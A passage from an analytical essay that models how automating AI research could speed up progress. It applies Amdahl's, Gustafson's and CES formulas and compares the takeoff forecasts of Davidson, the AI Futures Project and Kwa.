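In Trammell's model, effective research input is the smaller of two quantities. One is the raw input, such as researchers or the chips that run AI workers. The other is what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results. A good enough simulator of the robot factory would count, since it would let engineers test many changes at once. So would software that coordinates a team of AI agents. If a laboratory has AI labour equivalent to 10,000 researchers but its tools can keep only 1,000 of them usefully busy, doubling the capacity of the tools doubles the effective input, while doubling the number of AI copies doesn't change it. Trammell thinks raw inputs have usually been the scarcer of the two, and that automation could reverse this by making AI researchers very plentiful.

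After full automation, the outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the conventional prediction holds. If it lags behind research inputs but outpaces the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate of technology without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

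Experiments with small teams of AI agents have run into this kind of limit and have also raised it. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that, with a fixed budget, progress levelled off both when one agent worked for longer and when several worked in parallel. A single agent's proposals became more conservative as its record of past attempts grew. A team of four agents that communicated and had a way of forgetting beat the strongest alternative on all four tasks, by 1.9% to 15%. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents tuned small programs that run on graphics chips. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced programs with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than agents that explored independently.

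*AutoScientists* (2026) attributes an improvement in training a small language model to three teams of agents that worked on its architecture, training schedule and optimiser at the same time. Each experiment took five minutes on one chip, which suits parallel work unusually well. Results from teams of this size don't show how a thousand agents would perform, or what happens when an experiment lasts weeks.

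Trammell qualifies his argument in several ways. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and read one another's code and experiment logs without years of training. He therefore expects that switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. But copies of one model currently share the same biases. In his example, a large group of Einsteins could have been slower to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr. Developers may eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, though. Automation could also speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of researchers, such as better judgement about which experiments to run.

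He does not claim that the limit will prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion. Almost no one has studied the key parameter, which is how quickly better technology raises the ceiling on parallel work. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. His argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts that treat every additional copy as a full extra worker, but it can't be used to estimate how many copies are too many until someone runs this experiment at scale.

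### Smoothing the onset or postponing it

Scarce AI labour can make the speedup begin gradually rather than abruptly. The table below compares two laboratories that both automate ten percentage points more of their research each year. AI labour per researcher doubles every year in both, but one starts with $K = 0.5$ and the other with $K = 5$. The comparison assumes that people can return to automated tasks and that AI copies divide the work perfectly.

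| Year | Automated share ($f$) | $S$, starting from $K = 0.5$ | $S$, starting from $K = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 17 | 161 |

The two laboratories' speedups look almost alike for four years. In the fifth year, the speedup of the laboratory with few copies still grows at less than 69% a year, because the supply of AI labour limits it and that supply only doubles each year. The laboratory with plenty of copies has accumulated more AI workers than it could fully use. It puts them all to work as the last human tasks are automated, and the growth rate of its speedup rises from about 94% to more than 1,500% within a year. Both speedups then grow at close to 69% a year.

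This kind of smooth onset requires AI labour to stay scarce and grow steadily. If a laboratory has automated 99% of its research but has only nine human-equivalents of AI labour per researcher ($K = 9$), its speedup is 10. Raising $K$ to 99 would increase the speedup to 100 with no further automation. $K$ could rise that much quickly if the laboratory moved chips from serving customers to research, or found a way to run its models with much less compute.

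A limit on speed or numbers only postpones the acceleration if faster research soon lifts the limit. Suppose research reaches full automation in year five with $s = 10$, and AI researchers working at that pace raise $s$ to 100 during year six. The largest gain then comes a year after full automation. Trammell's intermediate case, in which parallelization technology lags behind research inputs but outpaces the frontier, follows the same pattern more slowly. A limit prevents the acceleration only if it keeps holding research back as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues point out that slow growth in the computing power that runs AI workers could also weaken the feedback from better AI to better algorithms, so a burst of acceleration might not continue.

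## What changes when researchers shift their effort and the mix of work?

The ceiling of $1/(1-f)$ already assumes that a laboratory redeploys its staff perfectly, so adding a further gain for redeployment would count it twice.

### When freed people cannot do the remaining work

In the earlier example of 80 programmers and 20 people who choose research directions, the speedup falls from 5 to 3 if half of the programmers never become any good at choosing directions. More generally, if a fraction $q$ of the freed people become fully useful on the remaining tasks, then

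$$S = 1 + q\,\frac{f}{1-f}$$

With $q = 0.5$, the speedup is 1.5 at $f = 0.5$, 5.5 at $f = 0.9$ and about 50 at $f = 0.99$. The curve still rises steeply near full automation, but the speedup there is roughly half the Amdahl ceiling. To reach a given speedup, the laboratory must therefore reduce the unautomated share to about half of what the ceiling would require.

If none of the programmers can switch to choosing research directions, the speedup stays at 1 until AI can choose them too, and then jumps to the AI speed factor. Poor redeployment therefore makes the acceleration later and more abrupt.

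$q$ may be well below 1 for the tasks that need the most judgement. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, cites a survey of eight AI researchers. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a gap anywhere near that size would make many of the freed people poor substitutes for the few who are best at choosing research directions.

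People move more easily between similar jobs. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents became good at troubleshooting, and one team stopped its sessions and put the time into other system improvements. Computing power is even easier to move. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

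### Letting the mix of work change

Amdahl's law also assumes that each unit of progress requires the same mix of tasks. A laboratory chose its mix when coding took a lot of researchers' time, and it has no reason to keep that mix once coding takes almost none.

Suppose a researcher spends one hour picking the most promising of ten ideas and nine hours testing it. If AI does the testing in negligible time, a result takes one hour instead of ten. But the researcher could also skip most of the picking, spend six minutes writing down all ten ideas, and have AI test every one. A result would then take six minutes, 100 times faster than the original ten hours, but would require ten tests instead of one.

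Economists represent such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. The elasticity $\sigma$ sets how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. For a large number of equally important tasks, numbered by $i$ from 0 to 1, research output is

$$R = \left(\int_0^1 r(i)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

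where $r(i)$ is the amount of work that goes into task $i$. Before AI, $L$ people spread themselves evenly over the tasks, so every $r(i)$ equals $L$ and so does $R$.

Now let AI take over a fraction $f$ of the tasks and do practically unlimited work on them. If $\sigma$ is below one, the exponent $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$ is negative, so a very large $r(i)$ adds almost nothing to the integral and the automated tasks drop out. The $L$ people all move to the remaining tasks, each of which gets $L/(1-f)$. That leaves

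$$R = \left[(1-f)\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}} = L\,(1-f)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

and dividing by the original output $L$ gives the largest possible speedup:

$$S = (1-f)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

Tadepalli derives the same upper limit. The values in the next table are calculated from the formula, not taken from any study. Forecasters choose quite different values of $\sigma$.

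| Automated share ($f$) | $\sigma = 0$ | $\sigma = 0.2$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 7.5 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 18 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 316 | 10,000 |

The column for $\sigma = 0$ is Amdahl's law. When $\sigma$ is 1 or higher, there is no ceiling. At $\sigma = 1$, output is a geometric mean of the work on each task, so if AI does half of the tasks, a hundredfold increase in its work raises output tenfold, and a ten-thousandfold increase raises it a hundredfold.

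The speedup is the product of two gains. Moving people to the remaining tasks contributes a factor of $1/(1-f)$, and changing the mix of work contributes $(1-f)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$. At $f = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, each is a factor of 10. If people cannot move, only the second gain remains. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) uses a CES model of this kind, in which every worker puts a fixed amount of effort into each task of a job. The paper makes this short-run assumption because most automation experiments take the same form. Such experiments therefore cannot measure what an organisation gains by moving people between tasks.

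A positive $\sigma$ makes research faster throughout, but it doesn't make the late rise any gentler. Differentiating $S$ gives

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{1}{1-\sigma}\cdot\frac{1}{1-f}\,\frac{df}{dt}$$

so the growth rate is the one that Amdahl's law implies, multiplied by the constant $1/(1-\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, it is twice as high at every point on every path. If the share left to people halves each year, the speedup quadruples each year instead of doubling. If automation advances by ten points a year, the growth rate still rises tenfold in the last year, from a higher starting level.

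The elasticity may also change. If $f$ stays at 0.9 while a laboratory finds ways of working that raise $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.5, the ceiling rises from 10 to 100 with no further automation. Forethought gives a reason to expect such a rise. Long-run economic estimates tend to show weaker bottlenecks between labour and capital than short-run ones, perhaps because firms eventually invent production methods that suit their most abundant inputs. Fast AI researchers might need only days or weeks to reorganise in this way. The argument is about labour and computing power, but it applies equally to different research tasks. It remains a conjecture because no laboratory has yet had such abundant AI labour.

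The high ceilings also require a great deal of AI labour. $K$ is again the number of human-equivalents of AI labour per researcher. With $f = 0.9$ and $K = 9$, Tadepalli's formula for a limited AI workforce gives a speedup of 10 whether $\sigma$ is 0 or 0.5, because people and AI together supply only ten times the original labour. Raising $K$ to 81 leaves the speedup at 10 if $\sigma$ is 0 but increases it to 50 if $\sigma$ is 0.5. In the second case, even $K = 1{,}000$ gives a speedup of only 93, against a ceiling of 100. A laboratory that is short of AI workers therefore gains little from being able to substitute one task for another.

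### Larger problems on larger machines

Computer engineers faced the same issue in the 1980s. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 for simulations of beam stress, surface waves and unstable fluid flow on a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. Serial work, which only one processor can do, took 0.4% to 0.8% of the running time. With those shares, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200.

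Gustafson's explanation was that people with a more powerful computer rarely run the same problem on it. They choose a finer grid or more time steps, and wait about as long for the answer as they did before. Loading the program and the other serial steps take no longer for the larger problem, so nearly all of the added work can be split among the processors. If $s'$ is the serial share of the time on a machine with $N$ processors, one processor would have needed

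$$s' + (1-s')N$$

times as long for the same job. With $s' = 0.004$ and $N = 1{,}024$, this "scaled speedup" is 1,020.

*Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (Gustafson, Montry and Benner, 1988) reports speedups of 502 to 637 on problems of fixed size, and 1,009 to 1,020 on problems that grew with the number of processors. The second set of figures is partly hypothetical, because the largest problems did not fit into one processor's memory and so could not be timed on it. The team measured how much time the processors lost to communication and idling, and subtracted it. If a job takes 10,000 seconds and the processors lose 40 of them, the efficiency is 99.6% and the scaled speedup is 99.6% of 1,024, or about 1,020.

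These results are consistent with Amdahl's law, because the larger problems had a different mix of work from the smaller ones. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) showed that the two formulas are mathematically the same and differ only in how they define the serial share. Gustafson measured it on the parallel machine, whereas Amdahl's formula uses the share on a single processor. One processor would take so long to run the enlarged parallel part that the serial share falls to between 0.0004% and 0.0008%. With those values, Amdahl's formula also gives speedups of 1,016 to 1,020.

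In AI research, the counterpart is running more experiments instead of running the same ones faster. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The company's computing power also grew significantly over that period, so coding agents may account for only part of the rise.

Extra experiments are harder to value than extra grid points. Suppose a researcher spends half the week on judgement and half on experiments, and AI then makes it possible to run ten times as many experiments in the same half-week. By Gustafson's formula, the researcher now does 5.5 weeks of work every week. But research advances 5.5 times as fast only if the tenth experiment is worth as much as the first and needs no extra thought to plan or interpret. If research needs judgement and experiments in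 fixed proportions, the researcher should spend less time on experiments and more on judgement, and research then advances 1.8 times as fast. The same problem arises when converting a rise in code output into researcher uplift.

A laboratory could also use less computing power for each experiment. Forethought suggests that abundant AI labour could design experiments better, run them at smaller scale and stop unpromising ones early. All three methods put more thought into each experiment to save computing power, which is the opposite of testing all ten ideas to save thought. But small experiments may not reveal the most important ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviewed past advances and found that researchers needed large amounts of computing power to develop and validate the biggest ones, and could not simply scale them up from small versions.

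Forethought has a reasonable reply to the claim that only large experiments count. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so researchers can run fewer experiments near that size. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought says it did not.

The available data are compatible with either view. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted CES functions to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power and labour are substitutes in their baseline version but complements in a second version, which accounts for the growing size of the leading models. The estimate therefore depends on the disputed question of whether small experiments can do the job of large ones.

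### Why some research fields would gain more than others

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* applies a CES function to research in general. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines, and the machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. Jones measures the strength of the bottlenecks by $\theta$, and the elasticity of substitution is $\sigma = 1/(1-\theta)$.

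In an earlier study, Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated $\theta$ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was negative in every field, which means $\sigma$ was below one, and for the median field it was about −1, or $\sigma = 0.5$. Those estimates came from differences among people on research teams, and machines may not combine with people in the same way.

Jones's examples use $\theta = -1$ and start from a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines. In each example, AI becomes infinitely productive at the tasks it performs.

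| What AI does | Largest increase in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Half of the current machine tasks, no human tasks | 1.44 times |
| All current machine tasks, no human tasks | 2.25 times |
| All current machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| All current machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

The last figure is far above the tenfold speedup that Amdahl's law gives for 90% automation. Perfecting the existing machines contributes a factor of 2.25. The remaining factor of 100 matches the entry for $f = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ in the table of CES ceilings.

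Jones identifies Amdahl's law with $\theta = -1$, an elasticity of 0.5, because the law combines the speeds of a computer's components as a harmonic mean. This is consistent with placing the law at $\sigma = 0$, because an elasticity of 0.5 produces the ceiling $1/(1-f)$ when a laboratory cannot move effort between tasks, and an elasticity of 0 produces the same ceiling when it can move effort freely. Jones lets the laboratory move its budget, so with $\theta = -1$ the gain from automating human tasks can reach the square of Amdahl's ceiling.

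For research to progress ten times faster, AI has to take over roughly half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. If it takes over 60% of them, its average productivity must also rise about a hundredfold, while at 80% a tenfold rise is enough. Jones applies this to what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Even an unlimited supply of such geniuses would not make a field advance ten times faster if computers cannot do more than half of what its human researchers do.

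Pure mathematics and software design, where nearly every task is mental, therefore have much better prospects than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work. AI research doesn't fit neatly into either group, because most of its tasks happen on a computer but many of them are experiments that use scarce chips.

Jones also has some informal evidence for strong bottlenecks. His computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. The same is true of particle physics. In a discussion of his paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall points out that computers radically improved some key tasks, but people still did a large share of the important ones. Jones adds that new tools may create new tasks for people, which would slow the growth of the automated share. These examples show that huge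 gains on a few tasks achieve little by themselves. They are less informative about what happens when AI takes over most tasks.

His multiples also describe only the initial increase in the rate of progress per dollar of research spending. If advances get harder to find as a field progresses, the long-run increase is smaller.

### Does human effort have to disappear all at once?

In Liang's model of the "novelty bottleneck", the human effort a task needs either grows in direct proportion to the task's size or does not grow at all, with no intermediate case such as growth with the square root of the size. This result seems to rule out a gradual transition. Liang considers it the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong.

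He treats a task as a series of $E$ decisions. A fraction $\nu$ of them are novel, meaning that the AI agent cannot guess what the person wants and has to be told. People also check the agent's output, correct its errors and divide up the work, and each of these activities takes a fixed amount of effort per decision. Total human effort is then

$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E$$

where the three $c$ terms are the costs of checking, correcting and dividing up. Unless all four terms in the bracket are zero, doubling $E$ doubles $H$.

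This describes how human effort varies with task size and implies nothing about how fast AI takes over from people. If a task has 1,000 decisions and the bracket adds up to 0.4, the task needs 400 units of human effort. As agents improve, the sum can fall to 0.04 and then 0.004, and the same task needs 40 units and then four. At every stage a task twice as large needs twice the effort, even though the effort for any given task has fallen smoothly by a factor of a hundred. In Liang's simulations, human effort per decision likewise falls from 1.05 to 0.06, with no jump in between, as the agent's chance of correctly inferring what the person wants rises from zero to 99%.

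The result depends on every decision having the same chance of needing a person, regardless of the task's size or how much of it is finished. Allowing the agent to be partly right on each decision, instead of only right or wrong, changes little. If every decision has at least a 1% chance of needing a person, a million decisions need at least 10,000 interventions on average.

An agent that learns during the task changes the result. Suppose the chance of needing a person is 1 at the first decision, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third, and so on. A task of 1,000 decisions then needs about 7.5 human decisions on average, and a task of a million needs about 14.4. This is the intermediate case that the model excludes, provided that the effort of checking and correcting falls similarly. Liang thinks such learning would require an architectural breakthrough. A hierarchy of decisions could also change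 the result, if one choice by a person settles many smaller ones.

Automatic checks can reduce human effort without either of these changes, because they let an agent replace some human judgement with trial and error. In one of Liang's calculations, where half of the decisions are novel, human effort per decision is 0.57 if only people can judge the output and 0.12 if a machine can check all of it. He accepts Gustafson's point for routine work, where agents let people take on more problems in the same time, but doubts that it helps with exploration at the frontier. This doubt applies most to research whose results only an expert can judge. A program can score much AI research, however, for example by measuring a model's error rate or the running time of code.

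Liang also concedes that $\nu$ changes over time, since work that was once novel becomes routine. He expects it to decline smoothly, as it did when writing, calculus and programming spread over decades, but he cannot rule out a sudden drop. His equation for $H$ holds in both cases.

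## How do takeoff models turn the share of automated research into a speedup?

To turn $1/(1-f)$ into a forecast, a modeller has to decide how the automated share grows, how easily one task can substitute for another, and how much extra labour helps when chips are scarce. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, the 2025 AI Futures Model and Thomas Kwa's smaller 2026 model differ in these choices. At an automated share of 99%, their formulas can give labour speedups that differ by a factor of 100. But the two later models give nearly the same progress multiplier, and their forecast dates depend heavily on how quickly the share rises.

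### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He wrote the report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His percentages cover the whole economy and weight tasks by economic value, so they are not the same as $f$.

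Davidson ranks tasks by the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do them. He sets the requirement for 20% of tasks and for 100% of tasks, then interpolates between the two. His summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives a best guess of 10,000 for the ratio between these requirements, which he calls the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). If the interpolation is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points, so going from 80% to 100% takes the same tenfold increase as going from 20% to 40%.

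The tasks combine through a CES function, the kind that gives the ceiling $(1-f)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$ when AI labour is plentiful. The automated share, the chips that run AI workers and the chips that run experiments determine the research input. More research makes software more efficient, although each further gain takes more work than the last. Better software raises effective compute, which automates more tasks.

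Davidson's central forecast was that the automated share of tasks would rise from 20% to 100% in about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Covering a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute in three years requires growth of about 22-fold a year. If the automated share rises in a straight line, it gains about 27 percentage points a year, and AI takes over the last tenth of the tasks in four and a half months. The speedup diverges at the end, as it does on the slower path of ten points a year.

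With Davidson's settings, the model predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost everything people can, would arrive in 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that computing power and algorithms have advanced faster than he expected, and that updated inputs move the median arrival date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The original dates are therefore obsolete, but later modellers kept the basic design of tasks, effective compute and a feedback from research to software.

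Epoch AI built a larger economic model on the same design. In *GATE* (2025), more capable AI automates labour, and companies decide how much to invest in chips and how to divide them between training and running models. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, any task in the model can eventually be automated, given enough compute and innovation. Economic growth in the model rises to between two and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year, and it accelerates most at high levels of automation. Davidson's later work with Tom Houlden, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, begins at full automation of AI research, so it doesn't need a curve for $f$.

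### Coding, experiments and research taste

Davidson and Epoch AI both estimated the compute required for AGI by comparison with the human brain. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, originally used a benchmark trend instead. It extrapolated METR's time horizon to estimate when AI would become an "Automated Coder", able to replace all the programmers at an AI company. Its earlier model for AI 2027 assigned progress multipliers directly to such milestones, whereas the AI Futures Model calculates them from the automated share of coding.

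The calculation starts with a CES function over coding tasks, with an elasticity of one third. Human and AI labour add up within each task, and the company allocates both optimally across tasks. When AI first becomes able to do a task, it is modestly efficient at it, and its efficiency improves as effective compute grows. The result is the coding uplift $U$, the amount of coding labour relative to what people would supply alone.

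Programmers working in parallel duplicate and delay one another's work, so the model takes roughly the square root of $U$. It then combines this with the computing power for experiments, $E$, to get the rate at which the company completes experiments:

$$X = \left[a\left(E^{0.65}\right)^{-0.155} + (1-a)\left(U^{0.5}\right)^{-0.155}\right]^{-1/0.155}$$

Here $X$, $E$ and $U$ all equal 1 at the starting point, and $a$ sets how much the experiments depend on chips. The exponent of −0.155 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.87, so labour and chips are slight complements, and even an unlimited supply of programmers cannot run experiments infinitely fast on a fixed number of chips.

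The value of $a$ follows from how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour and no extra chips. The model's 90% range for this maximum speedup is 2 to 201 times. At 20 times, the geometric mean of those two figures, $a$ is about 0.63. Doubling coding labour then makes experiments only 13% faster, and multiplying it by 100 makes them 2.1 times faster.

*Research taste* is the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from their results. It multiplies everything else:

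$$R = T\,X \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = R\,A^{1-\delta}$$

$T$ is the company's average taste, $R$ is its research output, and $A$ is the efficiency of its algorithms. The exponent $\delta$ measures how much harder further improvements become as $A$ rises. If $\delta$ is 0.65 and research output stays the same, a tenfold rise in $A$ cuts the percentage growth rate of $A$ to about a fifth of what it was.

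Doubling taste doubles research output, but doubling coding labour raises it by 13%. In the December version, a median researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces any researcher whose taste is worse than its own. At first it replaces only the weakest researchers, so average taste rises slowly. The average rises faster once AI's taste passes that of most of the staff.

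In this model, an automated share of 100% therefore means that all coding is automated, but not necessarily all research. People may still choose the experiments after the Automated Coder arrives. Full automation comes with a later milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. The AI Futures Project expects coding automation to matter less and less after the Automated Coder, because the supply of chips for experiments limits research. That supply doesn't limit the gains from taste.

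Separating coding from taste is useful, but the taste part of the model has little evidence behind it. The multiplier for top researchers comes partly from a survey with 12 respondents. It is also hard to know whether AI far above the human range would keep improving its choice of experiments at the same rate.

### Why the automation curve goes above 100%

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, an August revision of the model, the coding curve levels off at 105% by default. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the ceiling above 100% because they think it unrealistic that people would always remain better than AI at some important coding task. This argument supports a ceiling above 100% but gives no reason to prefer 105% to 101% or 120%.

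Coding uplift stays finite when the curve reaches 100%. The full model's median uplift at the Automated Coder milestone is 32. At that point AI has only just become able to do the last tasks and is still inefficient at them, so people remain useful on those tasks. This makes the transition at 100% much smoother than the formula for unlimited AI labour suggests. The CES ceiling gives the same uplift if unlimited AI labour does nine tenths of coding and people do the rest, since $10^{1.5}$ is about 32.

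In August the AI Futures Project also introduced a simpler way to estimate the date of this milestone. It assumes that uplift minus one, the part of the speedup due to AI, grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, estimated that coding uplift was 2 in August, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Raising the final uplift to the full model's 32 adds less than four months. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly a lower bound, would move the date to 2030.

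Amdahl's law and an ordinary logistic curve together produce the same exponential, because $S - 1 = (C/C_0)^{\beta}$ and effective compute $C$ grows exponentially. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a doubling time of five months means $\beta$ is about 0.65, near the top of the range Kwa uses for research as a whole. At $\beta = 0.4$, the doubling time would be about eight months. With a ceiling above 100%, the doubling time shortens as AI approaches full automation of coding. The simple extrapolation leaves out this effect, which the full model includes.

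### How the AI Futures forecasts have moved

The first version of the AI Futures Model gave later dates than the AI 2027 model, mainly because it assumed less acceleration before full automation. With median parameters, it put the expected arrival of a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to smaller effects from partly automated research, and one year each to the limited supply of chips for experiments, slower growth in staff and computing power, and other parameters.

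The old model assumed that halfway to a superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, AI would already provide half of the final speedup on a logarithmic scale. If uplift starts at 1.1 and ends at 20, the halfway value is 4.7. Interpolating uplift minus one on a logarithmic scale between the same endpoints gives a halfway uplift of only 2.4. The old model also did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, so a permanent twofold uplift would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. In Kwa's equation and the AI Futures Model, that gain fades as efficiency rises.

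In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Newer models had longer time horizons than expected. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three-year tasks to one-year tasks at an 80% success rate.

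The August revision brought the dates forward slightly. It anchored the model to coding uplift and company revenue as well as time horizons, and all three methods gave similar dates. The developers estimated many of the inputs using their own judgement, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be. They also accounted for the time needed to train a new model before a better algorithm takes effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

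### A smaller model that never reaches 100%

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In his February note for METR, Kwa points out that one of them, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His own model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It treats coding and research taste as part of one list of research tasks.

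The human part of the work sets the pace, as in Amdahl's law, and labour and computing power combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies powers of the two. With $L$ for human labour and $P$ for computing power, the efficiency of algorithms grows at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} P^{\zeta} A^{1-\delta}$$

The share $f$ is a logistic function of the logarithm of effective compute, $A \times P$. Kwa runs many simulations with inputs from the following ranges.

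| Input | Range or path |
|---|---|
| Return to labour, $\alpha$ | about 0.1 to 0.35 |
| Combined return, $\alpha + \zeta$ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Growing difficulty of improvements, $\delta$ | 0.3 to 1 |
| Steepness of automation, $\beta$ | about 0.24 to 0.67 |
| Automated share in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| Human labour, $L$ | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
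| Computing power, $P$ | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly each year, from a doubling in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

The median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032, though the note gives both the middle and the end of the year. By a rough calculation, if $f$ starts at 0.375 and $\beta$ is 0.4, reaching 99% takes about 350,000 times as much effective compute. With 13-fold growth a year, that would take five years, until the start of 2031. The simulation takes longer because computing power grows more slowly after 2029 and software becomes harder to improve.

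Kwa expects research output to reach 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035. Automation contributes much less to this growth than the Amdahl curve might suggest. With inputs from the middle of his ranges, growth in computing power multiplies research output by about 110, and growth in staff multiplies it by 1.75. Raising the automated share from 37.5% to 99.9% multiplies labour by 625 but output by only 3.9, because the model raises the 625 to a power of about 0.21. Together, the three factors multiply output by about 760.

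### Is Kwa's model conservative?

Kwa calls the model conservative for a third reason, besides the 100% ceiling and the lack of substitution between tasks. He leaves out any faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons and starts from software efficiency growing fivefold a year, and both assumptions make his dates later. The model also has no separate term for research taste, so he warns that progress could be faster than it predicts once superhuman AI researchers arrive.

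Kwa acknowledges that Cobb-Douglas works in the opposite direction. It allows unlimited computing power to produce unlimited progress from a fixed amount of labour, which the AI Futures Model rules out. He doubts that the difference matters for his dates. He estimates that the ratio of effective labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. He also finds very large gains from unlimited computing power less implausible than his critics do.

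Kwa's model makes another optimistic assumption, that automated tasks never hold research back. It gives a lab the full Amdahl speedup even if the lab has too few AI workers to reach it. With a return to labour near 0.2, this assumption affects progress less than it affects the labour speedup, but it still means the model is not conservative in every respect.

One of the AI Futures Model's developers thought Kwa's simulations gave an implausibly high probability that automation would reach 99% before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than his model's output. The developer also doubted that uplift estimates would narrow the range of forecasts much more than time horizons do, because so little data existed. Kwa hoped for better data later in the year. He could not test his model on past progress, because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

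A commenter then tested the choice of Cobb-Douglas by replacing it with a CES function, in which a shortage of either labour or computing power could limit progress. The change delayed 99% automation by perhaps two years. The commenter also ran the model with no improvement in algorithms, and it still reached 99% automation by 2045.

Kwa's inputs explain the second result, which is surprising for a model of automated research. The growth in computing power he assumes is enough by itself to raise effective compute roughly 200,000-fold by 2045, close to the 350,000-fold increase in the rough calculation above. The forecast therefore depends on companies adding chips for two decades and on each additional order of magnitude of effective compute automating a similar fraction of the remaining work. Both assumptions come from outside the feedback loop. Kwa agreed that the shape of the automation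 curve was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

Some of his other results are less sensitive. In METR's analysis, the median year of 99% automation stays at 2034 even with $\delta = 0.9$, which makes improvements much harder to find. Slow automation delays it beyond 2036 only if software efficiency has to rise more than 37-fold for AI to go from doing 50% of the work to 73%.

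### The same shares through each formula

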